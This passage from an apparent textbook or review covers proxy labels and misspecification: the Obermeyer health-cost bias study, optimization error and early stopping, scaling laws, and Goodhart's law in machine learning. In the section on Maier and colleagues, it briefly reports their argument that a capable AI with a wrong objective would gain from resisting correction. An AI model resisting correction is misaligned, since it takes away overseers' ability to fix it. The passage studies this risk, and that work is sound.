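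The algorithm worked when judged by its label. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, versus 3.8 for White patients, and they also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia.

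This happens because the health system spends an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to access, lower trust in the health system and discrimination as possible causes. A richer model class or more claims data would predict costs more accurately but would not remove this gap between cost and need.

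They first estimated the effect with a simulation that repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which a deployed algorithm would have to predict.

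They then trained new algorithms on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The algorithms used the same method and still excluded race, so the comparison isolates the choice of label. For patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score, Obermeyer and colleagues report:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
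| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group identified, and that group accounted for a somewhat smaller part of total spending. A third label, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, was also reasonable, since the programs aim mainly to prevent them. NIHCM's *Research Insights* summarizes the study as showing that bias falls significantly when the model uses health status as well as spending.

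Doctors' judgement corrected little of the error. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

All the new algorithms predicted each other's outcomes reasonably well, and total cost is strongly correlated with health, so an average over all patients can hide most of the problem. Black patients contributed about 12% of the patient-years in the sample. If proxy and goal risk differ by 0.02 on average, and the whole difference falls on Black patients, the difference for them is about 0.17. An analyst who cares about particular groups needs a separate Δ for each.

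Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the error because they had information that researchers outside the company usually lack. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, and could link them to medical records, which measure health by diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs rather than by spending. They also had to check that the program had not changed patients' health much, because if it had, the health measures would have partly reflected the algorithm's selections.

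Obermeyer and colleagues note that there is no single precise way to measure health, and the measures they used are still imperfect. For example, a count of diagnosed conditions depends on seeing a doctor, so it probably understates illness among patients with poor access to care. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care. Health data can show that cost is a poor proxy for need, but testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the program.

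## Optimization error and training that stops early, since 2007

Most of the guarantees so far apply to the predictor with the lowest training loss in its class, but training rarely finds that predictor. An iterative algorithm has to stop at some point, often because time runs out, and Bottou and Bousquet asked how close to the minimum it needs to get. They saw no need to minimize the training loss very accurately, because it only approximates the population risk.

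### Three errors and two kinds of limit

Let f̂_ERM be the exact minimizer of the training loss and f̂ the predictor that training returns. The excess risk then has three parts:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f̂_ERM) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̂) − R(f̂_ERM)]

The brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. A designer influences them through the size of the class, the number of examples and the tolerance ρ, which is how far above its minimum the training loss may remain. Bottou and Bousquet describe the typical effects of increasing each one:

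| Increase in | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class size | falls | rises | varies | rises |
| Number of examples | unchanged | falls | varies | rises |
| Tolerance | unchanged | unchanged | rises | falls |

They call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem, the designer can use every example and run the optimizer until the optimization error is negligible, which leaves the familiar trade-off between approximation and estimation error. In a large-scale problem, a looser optimization tolerance saves time that the designer can use for more examples or a larger function class.

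### Why a poor optimizer can learn better

Gradient descent computes the slope of the training loss over all n examples and moves the parameters a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example at random, takes a step downhill on that example's loss alone, and repeats with smaller and smaller steps. Its steps are noisy, but each takes 1/n as much computation.

Bottou and Bousquet compared the time that the two methods need to reach a tolerance ρ when the predictor is linear in its d parameters and the loss is convex. Up to constant factors, the times are

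gradient descent: n·d·κ·log(1/ρ)

SGD: d·ν·κ²/ρ

κ is the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature of the training loss, and ν is an upper bound on the trace in Takeuchi's penalty. That trace equals d if the model is correct. The time for gradient descent depends on ρ only through a logarithm, so it is a much better optimizer than SGD at tight tolerances, but the time for SGD does not depend on n.

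Suppose there are 100 parameters and a million examples, with κ = 10 and ν = 100. With the constant factors set to 1, the numbers of operations are:

| Tolerance | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.5 billion | 33 million |
| 0.001 | 6.9 billion | 1 billion |
| 0.000001 | 14 billion | 1 trillion |

The right tolerance depends on the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet use a bound of the form ((d/n)·log(n/d))^α, where α lies between 1/2 and 1 depending on the loss and the data. In this example the bound is about 0.0009 for α = 1 and 0.03 for α = 1/2. Reducing the tolerance far below the bound makes little difference to the population risk. SGD is about 7 times faster at a tolerance of 0.0009 and about 100 times faster at 0.03. At 0.03 it needs only about 330,000 steps, so it reaches that tolerance without using most of the million examples.

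With a fixed time budget, the faster method can also process more examples. Halving the excess risk doubles the time SGD needs, whatever α is. If α is 1/2, it more than quadruples the time gradient descent needs, because every step must pass over four times as many examples. Bottou and Bousquet concluded that stochastic methods generalize best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

The comparison uses upper bounds and depends on the constants. If κ were 1,000 instead of 10, SGD would take about 14 times as long as gradient descent to reach 0.001 on the same million examples. SGD would be faster again with enough additional examples, but that would not help a designer who has only a million.

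### When stopping short lowers the risk

Bottou and Bousquet treat the optimization error as an increase in population risk that grows with the tolerance. But f̂_ERM minimizes the training loss, not the population risk, so stopping training before reaching it can give a predictor with lower population risk. The optimization error is then negative.

The shrinkage example, in which a sample average has a true mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, shows this. Suppose the average comes from two observations, each with variance 1, and an analyst estimates the mean by gradient descent on the squared loss. She starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, so each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the sample average. In expectation over samples:

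| Steps | Share of the distance covered | Training loss above its minimum | Excess risk | Optimization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.16 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The class contains the true mean, so the approximation error is zero. The estimation error is 0.50 in every row. The training loss falls at every step, but the excess risk is lowest about two-thirds of the way to the minimizer of the training loss, where the optimization error is −0.17. The optimization error is negative whenever the analyst stops between one-third of the way and the end.

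A decomposition in Chen, Jin and Yu's *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) helps explain the gain. It splits the excess risk into the gap between population risk and training loss, the distance of the training loss from its minimum, and a term that does not depend on when training stops. In this example, stopping after five steps instead of converging adds 0.16 to the training loss but reduces the gap between population risk and training loss from 1.00 to 0.67, so the excess risk falls by 0.17.

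This gap is the optimism of the estimate. It shrinks because raising one observation by 1 moves the stopped estimate by only 0.34, compared with 0.5 for the sample average. Chen and colleagues call an algorithm stable if replacing one training example changes its loss on any case only slightly. They prove that for smooth convex losses, the worst-case instability and the worst-case distance of the training loss from its minimum add up to at least a constant divided by √n at every step of any iterative algorithm. An accelerated method that minimizes the training loss faster than gradient descent must therefore be less stable. The result does not give a rule for when to stop.

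Some papers nevertheless state that all three errors are nonnegative. Maier and colleagues, for example, evaluate all three on the population objective and write that any single nonzero term shows that training missed the objective. Only the approximation and estimation errors have to be nonnegative, because f* minimizes the population risk over all predictors and f_F minimizes it over the class. The optimization error can be negative, as long as its sum with the estimation error is at least zero.

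Estimation error and optimization error can cancel exactly. If the sample average is 1.5 and the analyst stops two-thirds of the way to it, her estimate is 1, the true mean. The estimation error is 0.25, the optimization error is −0.25 and the excess risk is zero. Exact cancellation almost never happens, so their conclusion that trained models do not perfectly minimize the population objective still holds. The mistake matters more for someone deciding how long to train, because it implies that further optimization always lowers the population risk. They list early stopping as a deliberate source of optimization error, and one good reason to stop early is that this error can be negative.

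Other papers define optimization error as the gap between the training loss and its minimum (the third column of the table above). This gap cannot be negative, and under this definition the three errors add up to an upper bound on the excess risk rather than to the excess risk itself.

Early stopping works in much the same way with several parameters. Suppose the analyst fits the four farms, whose yields have noise with standard deviation 1, by gradient descent on half the residual sum of squares, starting with both coefficients at zero and using a step size of 0.1. Each step closes 58% of the remaining distance to the least-squares estimate in the combination of effects that the data determine well, but less than 2% in the combination they determine badly. After 30 steps the expected squared errors of the two coefficients add up to 2.55, compared with 6.00 at convergence. Ridge regression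 with k = 0.25 gave the same total. For new yields on the same farms, the part of the excess risk that comes from the two coefficients is 0.35 instead of 0.50, so the optimization error is about −0.15.

Early stopping pulls an estimate towards its starting point. Like a shrinkage factor or a ridge penalty, it helps only if the truth is reasonably close to the value it pulls towards. Analysts usually choose the stopping time by tracking the loss on held-out labels, so the choice depends on the recorded labels and not on the goal.

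### Scaling laws as an error decomposition

Developers of large language models have more text than they can process cheaply, so their problem is largely limited by computing time. They have to divide a budget between a larger model and more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for this choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

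L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Their fit was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The paper is best known for concluding that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using a similar amount of computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

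The formula looks like a risk decomposition in which E is the lowest achievable risk, the term in N is approximation error, and the term in D is estimation error. In the worked example, the expected population risk is about 0.0956 + 0.18/n for lines and 0.09 + 0.27/n for quadratics, so the data term grows with the number of parameters.

The data term in Hoffmann's formula does not grow with model size N, so for any fixed amount of text D, the formula predicts that a larger model always has lower loss. The classical trade-off predicts that loss eventually rises as the model grows. Experiments in which variance falls as networks widen may partly explain the difference, but the formula could not have produced a rise because it has no interaction between N and D.

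The data term also combines estimation error and optimization error. Hoffmann's models saw each token about once, so D measured both the amount of text and the length of training, and the fit cannot separate the benefit of fresh examples from the benefit of further optimization. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues varied the amount of text and the length of training separately by repeating text. They found that up to about four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as an equal amount of fresh text, and that the value of further repetition eventually fell to zero. So for the early passes, much of what the data term measures seems to be optimization.

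The split between the terms is also much less certain than the total. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data from a figure and fitted the same formula again. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two fits give:

| Fit | Constant | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
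| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The predicted losses differ by about 2%, but the data term halves and the constant rises by more than the whole model-size term. Nobody can observe the constant, because it is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on an infinite amount of text. It is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the data, so small changes in the exponents change it a lot. Even a precise estimate would equal the lowest achievable risk only if the approximation error of this model family vanished as the models grew.

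Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, measured the error components first and then fitted a law. They studied 169 vision models, each an encoder pretrained with little supervision that turns an image into a list of numbers. A linear classifier, called a probe, then learns to name the object from those numbers. Errors can arise because the architecture is too limited, the pretraining produces numbers that a linear probe cannot use well, the probe is trained on few labelled images, or the encoder was pretrained on finitely many images.

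Retraining each encoder would have taken too much compute, so Dubois and colleagues changed only the images they used to train and test the probe. Testing a probe on its own training images estimates what its error would be with unlimited data. Testing it on images that the encoder had seen but the probe had not adds the error from the probe's finite sample. Testing it on images that neither had seen adds the error from the encoder's finite sample. The approximation error, which they estimated from the training error of a fully supervised model with the same architecture, was negligible. In recent models, the largest source of error was the probe's finite sample.

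This split can predict which model suits which amount of data. With all the labels, the encoders SwAV and MSN reached 76% and 74% accuracy. With three labelled images per class, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN to 63%. The order reversed because SwAV's representations were more usable but its probe needed more examples. A law with two fitted parameters, based on the estimated components and the number of labelled images, explained 94% of the variance in held-out settings and did better than standard scaling laws. Unlike Hoffmann's terms, the components in this law have a meaning independent of the fit. However, there is no separate term for optimization, so if the probe's training doesn't reach its minimum, the resulting error is counted in the other terms.

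None of these laws has a term for the distance between the labels and a goal. In the worked example, the constant for quadratics is 0.09 regardless of what people want. For language models, the constant measures how unpredictable the text is. A developer could lower it by training and testing only on repetitive boilerplate, which would not make the model more truthful or helpful.

### What has been proved about all three errors together

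Unlike a fitted law, which describes models already trained, a theorem would guarantee the result of training in advance. Most theorems about neural networks assume that training finds the exact minimum, so they set the optimization error to zero. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the analyses that drop this assumption.

The analyses they present in detail compare the trained network with a network h that a mathematician constructs to lie close to f*. The excess risk then satisfies

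R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ [R(h) − R(f*)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(h)] + 2·(largest gap between training loss and population risk in the class)

The middle term can be negative, because the trained network may fit the sample better than h. It is at most the gap between the training loss and its minimum, so we can bound it by proving that the trained network fits the sample better than h or nearly as well.

The proofs use a special architecture in which many small networks run in parallel and the output is a weighted sum of their results. The small networks start with random weights, and if there are enough of them, then with high probability some start close to each component of h. Gradient descent then mainly has to select these networks by finding good weights for the sum, which is a convex problem. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights inside the small networks back if they have drifted too far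 from their starting values.

For regression with d inputs and a target of smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the expected squared error of the trained network is at most about n^(−β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ten inputs and β = 2, halving this bound takes 128 times as many examples. At the best possible rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), it would take about 11 times as many. Jiao and colleagues report that a related analysis, which uses a different activation function and omits the step that moves the weights back, gives a rate arbitrarily close to the best.

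The theorem's requirements are far from practice. The number of small networks must grow faster than n^(c(log n + 1)) for some constant c. If c were 1, a thousand examples would require more than 10²³ networks, and the number of training steps grows with the square of the number of networks. Jiao and colleagues note that the proofs do not cover ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way. Researchers have proved guarantees for SGD in specific regression models, but proving them for adaptive methods such as Adam, which many developers use for large networks, remains an open problem.

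The theory covers less for language models. In one analysis that Jiao and colleagues describe, a network can reproduce the true next-token probabilities exactly if its width is of order V^(L+1), where V is the vocabulary size and L is the sequence length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sequences of 100 tokens, V^(L+1) has 475 digits. The analysis includes an optimization error but does not estimate it.

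The error bound also contains a term that no amount of training removes. The researchers assume that each text in the corpus arises from a hidden task, so a short prompt may be compatible with several tasks. Suppose a user enters a French sentence, and that in the corpus such a sentence is followed by an English translation 70% of the time and by more French otherwise. The theory compares the model's answer with the correct answer for translation, the likelier task, and adds an ambiguity term of 0.3 to the bound. The bound does not cover the model's error for a user who wanted more French.

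## Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law? The debate since 2017

Since 2017 researchers have disagreed about whether overfitting, in which a predictor fits chance features of its training sample, is an instance of Goodhart's law. If training runs too long, the training loss can keep falling while the population risk rises, much as teaching to the test can raise a school's scores while its students' understanding falls. If overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law, the remedies for it that work in machine learning might also help schools, firms and AI developers that rely on imperfect measures.

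### Four ways a proxy can fail

Charles Goodhart, an economist, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the shorter wording about measures and targets. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed that the law covers at least four mechanisms. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced the more detailed account that he wrote with David Manheim. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the four as follows:

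- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the relation that people observed between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the relation. A teacher who alters grades raises the grades without teaching anything.
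- **Adversarial:** other people with their own goals respond to the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, people bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

It is not obvious which kind of Goodhart's law overfitting belongs to. The regressional kind is a closer match than the extremal kind, because a finite sample adds noise to the measured loss of every predictor. However, Garrabrant's original post classed many cases of overfitting as extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant put underfitting in the extremal group. A learner may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are small in the observed region, and selection may then move to a region where they are large. The worked example's line, x − 1/6, fails in a similar way when x ranges up to 2 instead of 1.

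*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law does not seem to be about the regressional kind, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. This is a fair point about Goodhart's own subject, monetary policy, where banks and borrowers change their behaviour when a central bank targets a quantity. The noise in a training sample does not change when a learner optimizes against it.

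### Selecting the highest score

Suppose the goal values of many items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The goal then accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of the proxy's variance, so an item with a proxy score of m has an expected goal value of 0.8m. An item that scores 3 has an expected goal value of 2.4 and expected noise of 0.6. The noise averages zero over all the items, but it averages more than zero over items picked for their high scores.

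Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. In this model, it only makes the chosen item's expected goal value lower than its score. For example, an item that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 3.2. Choosing the item with the highest score is still the best policy.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, someone who believes the highest estimate will be disappointed by about 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.04.

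The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) revised their figures for this case after a reader found an error in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best of the three options 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 first published.

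They recommended Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, or "disciplined skepticism". In the example above, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, credits them with the term and says that his own overlapping article, published a year later, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The adjustment can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. If the noise variance is 1 but the analyst believes it is 0.25, she expects an item that scores 3 to have a true value of 2.4, when the average for such items is 1.5.

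She can avoid this problem by measuring the chosen item again. The noise in the new measurement did not influence the choice, so it averages zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) links this remedy to testing predictors on data they were not trained on.

### Predictors as the items

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, map supervised learning onto this model. The items are predictors. A predictor f has goal value −R(f), the negative of its population risk, and proxy score −R̂(f), the negative of its training loss. The noise is the proxy score minus the goal value, R(f) − R̂(f), and ERM selects the predictor with the highest proxy score.

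The million coin-tossing predictors are an extreme case because they all have the same goal value, so ERM selects only noise. With 100 examples, the expected disappointment is about 0.24.

In most classes, some predictors really are better than others. Suppose the true error rates are roughly normal, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05. With 336 training examples, the sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.025, so its variance is a quarter of that of the true error rates, as in the example above. A predictor with a training error of 0.15 is three standard deviations better than average, and its expected true error is about 0.30 − 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.18. With 33,600 examples, its expected true error would be about 0.15.

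This calculation requires a distribution of predictors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that they do not know which distribution describes a model's parameters after long training, and that this makes it unclear how their analysis could predict overfitting.

### Whether the remedies carry over

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that studying overfitting can help people understand Goodhart problems in general. He proposed a "strong version" of the law, in which optimizing a proxy too efficiently makes performance on the goal worse. He noted that the optimizer's curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why performance on the goal declines. In his view, a common cause of the decline is a model whose capacity roughly matches the task. In his toy experiment with ten data points, models with 4 and with 10,000 parameters gave smooth fits,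 while a model with 10 parameters fluctuated wildly between the points.

He suggested that remedies for overfitting might have counterparts elsewhere:

| Remedy for overfitting | Suggested counterpart |
|---|---|
| Training examples that resemble the cases in use | Laws and incentives that directly encourage what people want |
| A penalty on large parameters | Court fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits |
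| Random noise during training | Random delays in securities trades |
| Early stopping | A short time between a call for proposals and the deadline |
| A smaller model | Limits on campaign finance |

A much larger model can also reduce overfitting, but he thought making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals would be a terrible idea.

Critics of the analogy reply that most of these remedies are specific to overfitting. A standard counterexample is a factory that is rewarded for the number of nails it makes and so produces tiny, useless ones. Let a be the number of nails and b their size, suitably scaled. Suppose the value of the output is a + b and the factory can produce any combination with a² + b² ≤ 2. If it starts at a = b = 0.5, the value is 1. It can raise a to 1.32 without making the nails smaller, which raises the value to 1.82. To make more, it has to shrink them, and at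 the maximum of a = 1.41, b is 0 and the value has fallen to 1.41. The count is exact, so there is no noise for more data to average out.

The critics are right about more data and much larger models, which bring a learner closer to f*, the best predictor of the recorded labels, but not necessarily closer to the goal. Their case is less clear for regularization and early stopping, which also limit how far a learner moves towards a wrong target. In the worked example, shrinking the quadratic's curvature helped if people wanted x but not if they wanted x³.

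It is harder to decide how strong the remedy should be. Early stopping works in machine learning because the developer watches the loss on held-out examples, which estimates the population risk. A deadline for proposals provides no such estimate. To find out when test preparation starts to harm learning, a school needs a measure of learning separate from the test.

### Errors that new data repeat

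Generalization bounds control only the part of regressional Goodhart caused by noise that would change in a new sample of the data, though they are sometimes described as controlling all of it.

Suppose a firm wants to find its most skilled workers. Skill has a variance of 1, and a supervisor rates each worker many times. In one case, all the noise is fresh, with a variance of 25 for each rating. In the other, each rating has fresh noise with a variance of 5, but the supervisor also has a lasting wrong impression of each worker, with a variance of 0.2 across workers. With 100 ratings per worker, the noise in the average has a variance of 0.25 in both cases. The expected skill of a worker with an average rating of 3 is:

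| Ratings per worker | Only fresh noise | Fresh noise and lasting impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 2.82 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 2.99 | 2.50 |
| Unlimited | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Both cases show the regressional effect, and a firm that has only the 100-rating averages cannot tell them apart. More ratings from the same supervisor would remove the effect in one case but leave most of it in the other. A second supervisor with independent impressions would halve the variance of the lasting part of the error.

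In ERM, the selected item is a predictor, so the lasting error is the difference between the predictor's population risk and its risk against the goal. Generalization bounds cover the fresh noise even if it is non-normal or depends on the goal. They do not include the lasting error, so the linking inequality has to add it as a separate term, Δ.

An error that is permanent for one training example can still act as independent noise for a predictor. Suppose the supervisor misreads one file in ten, and which files she misreads has nothing to do with x. A predictor that sees only x averages over many files, so adding files reduces the effect of her mistakes. If the firm instead uses the records to pick individual jobs for a prize, it selects for her mistakes, and checking the same records again will not help.

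### How thick the tails are

In the normal example, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this depends on how often very large errors occur. They assume that the discrepancy ξ between proxy and goal is independent of the goal, and examine the correlation between proxy and goal among the items with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection harms the goal.

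With normal distributions, the correlation disappears very slowly as selection gets stricter. In the example with noise variance 0.25, it is 0.89 over all items and about 0.53 within the top 1%. Yet the average goal value of the top 1% is 2.38, and stricter selection raises it further.

Power-law discrepancies behave differently, because very large values are much more common. Take a goal that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Suppose the discrepancy is either normal or follows a power law, where the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. The average goal value of the selected items is:

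| Share selected | Normal discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Limit of strict selection | 1 | 0.50 |

With the power law, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error, and an item with a low goal value is nearly as likely to have such an error as an item with a high goal value. In the limit, selecting by score is therefore no better than choosing at random.

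El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule for how far selection can safely go. They advise against selecting less than the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, or less than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Under their rule, safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for the power law in the table, where the best share to select is about 10%, partly because their formulas use a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the correct value is 1/12. This error does not affect their conclusion that thick tails can make further selection harmful.

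If both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches similar conclusions and adds that selection is never worse than a random choice when the discrepancy is independent of the goal. An item with a higher goal value needs a smaller discrepancy to pass any threshold, so the items that pass have, on average, at least the mean goal value of all items.

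This guarantee fails without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has mean zero and the same small variance at every goal value, but its tail is thickest where the goal value is worst. Stricter selection then lowers the expected goal value without limit. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past content changes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal. The setting that scored highest on their measure had a goal value of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

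Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence. If goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal value of items that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

For a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the factor is 0.8. It falls to 0.73 if c = 0.2, because the discrepancy then makes up a larger share of every high score, and rises to 0.94 if c = −0.2. The correlation within the selected group goes to zero while the goal keeps rising, which they call benign. They require the goal to vary more than the discrepancy. Without this condition, selection can lower the goal even though no tail is thick. For example, the factor is −0.25 if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5.

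In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. Strict selection drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value. They report that a lighter tail on the discrepancy makes this worse, but that holds only in the limit. Suppose the chance that the discrepancy exceeds x is 1/x² for the thicker tail and 1/x⁴ for the lighter one. Among items that score above 10, the average goal value is about 0.14 with the thicker tail and 5.6 with the lighter. Above 100, the lighter tail gives the lower average, about 0.00000001 compared with 0.0001.

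### Maier, Maier and David's case for a limit

Maier and colleagues apply these results to AI training. They treat estimation error as "a second source of misspecification" because a finite sample specifies the learning objective for only some possible inputs, and many more predictors fit the sample than are optimal for the population. They argue that the same reasoning applies to the gaps between the training objective and the goal, between the population objective and the goal, and between the training and population objectives.

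They argue that avoiding the strong Goodhart's law requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. They consider a thin tail unlikely for a system meant to satisfy human preferences, because the discrepancy can grow in every direction the objective leaves open. They also argue that nobody can determine the tails, or find in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do harm, because nobody can write the goal down as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. They add that a capable system with the wrong objective would gain from resisting correction, so passing the point of harm could be irreversible.

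### Sampling noise with a bounded loss

The tail results apply poorly to the gap between training loss and population risk when the loss is bounded. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1. For a predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality also implies that large gaps are about as rare as under a normal distribution, so sampling noise has no thick tail.

More can be proved when the loss counts mistakes and the pool of predictors is fixed before anyone sees the sample. The number of mistakes a predictor makes on n examples then follows a binomial distribution that depends only on its true error rate. Fewer mistakes make a lower error rate more likely relative to a higher one. A stricter limit on training mistakes therefore never raises the expected error rate of the predictors that pass, so the strong Goodhart's law cannot arise in this way.

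A learner can still overfit by enlarging the pool. Suppose the pool contains one predictor with a true error of 0.3, and the learner adds the million coin-tossing predictors. With 100 examples, the training error of ERM's choice falls from about 0.30 to 0.26, while its expected true error rises from 0.30 to about 0.46. Within the enlarged pool, though, requiring fewer training mistakes still lowers the mean true error. Averaged over samples, it is about 0.46 for predictors with at most 26 mistakes and about 0.31 for those with at most 20.

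The tail theorems describe the effect of a stricter threshold on a fixed pool. Training a flexible model for longer may be more like enlarging the pool, because the model can reach predictors it could not reach earlier. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also warns that optimization is not the same as conditioning on a high score. A generalization bound for the larger class covers both cases, although it may be too loose to be useful.

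An unbounded loss removes this protection. Suppose one job in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a learner estimates the share of fraud by maximum likelihood from 100 jobs. About 90% of such samples contain no fraud, so the estimate is zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. It is therefore infinite for any fraudulent job, which makes the population risk infinite. This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, in which the largest errors occur where the goal value is worst. If the learner gives every outcome a probability of at least 0.0001, the loss cannot exceed 9.2.

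A developer can also use held-out examples to tell roughly when the population risk starts to rise, so the claim that nobody can locate the point where further optimization does harm does not apply to estimation error. Calling estimation error a form of misspecification hides this difference between them.

The claim is stronger for the gap between population risk and goal, where held-out labels repeat the same errors. Even there, people can sometimes measure part of the goal, as in experiments with learned reward models. Where they cannot, Maier and colleagues' remedy is hard to apply, because leaving a safety margin before a harmful point requires some idea of where that point lies. Stopping too early also lowers the goal value achieved if the discrepancy has thin tails. In the table above, a developer who stopped at the top 49% because she feared a power law would get an average goal value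 of 0.74 under a normal discrepancy, compared with 0.94 at the top 1%.

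## Learning goals from human choices with a wrong model of the chooser, since 2017

Developers who cannot write a goal down or label it directly often try to infer it from people's choices. The learning algorithm needs a rule that links preferences to behaviour, such as "people usually pick the option that benefits them more". It searches for the preferences that best explain the recorded choices under this rule. If the rule is wrong, the algorithm still returns the best-fitting preferences, but they may differ greatly from the real ones. A system trained to satisfy the inferred preferences will then optimize for the wrong goal.

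### Inferring values from actions

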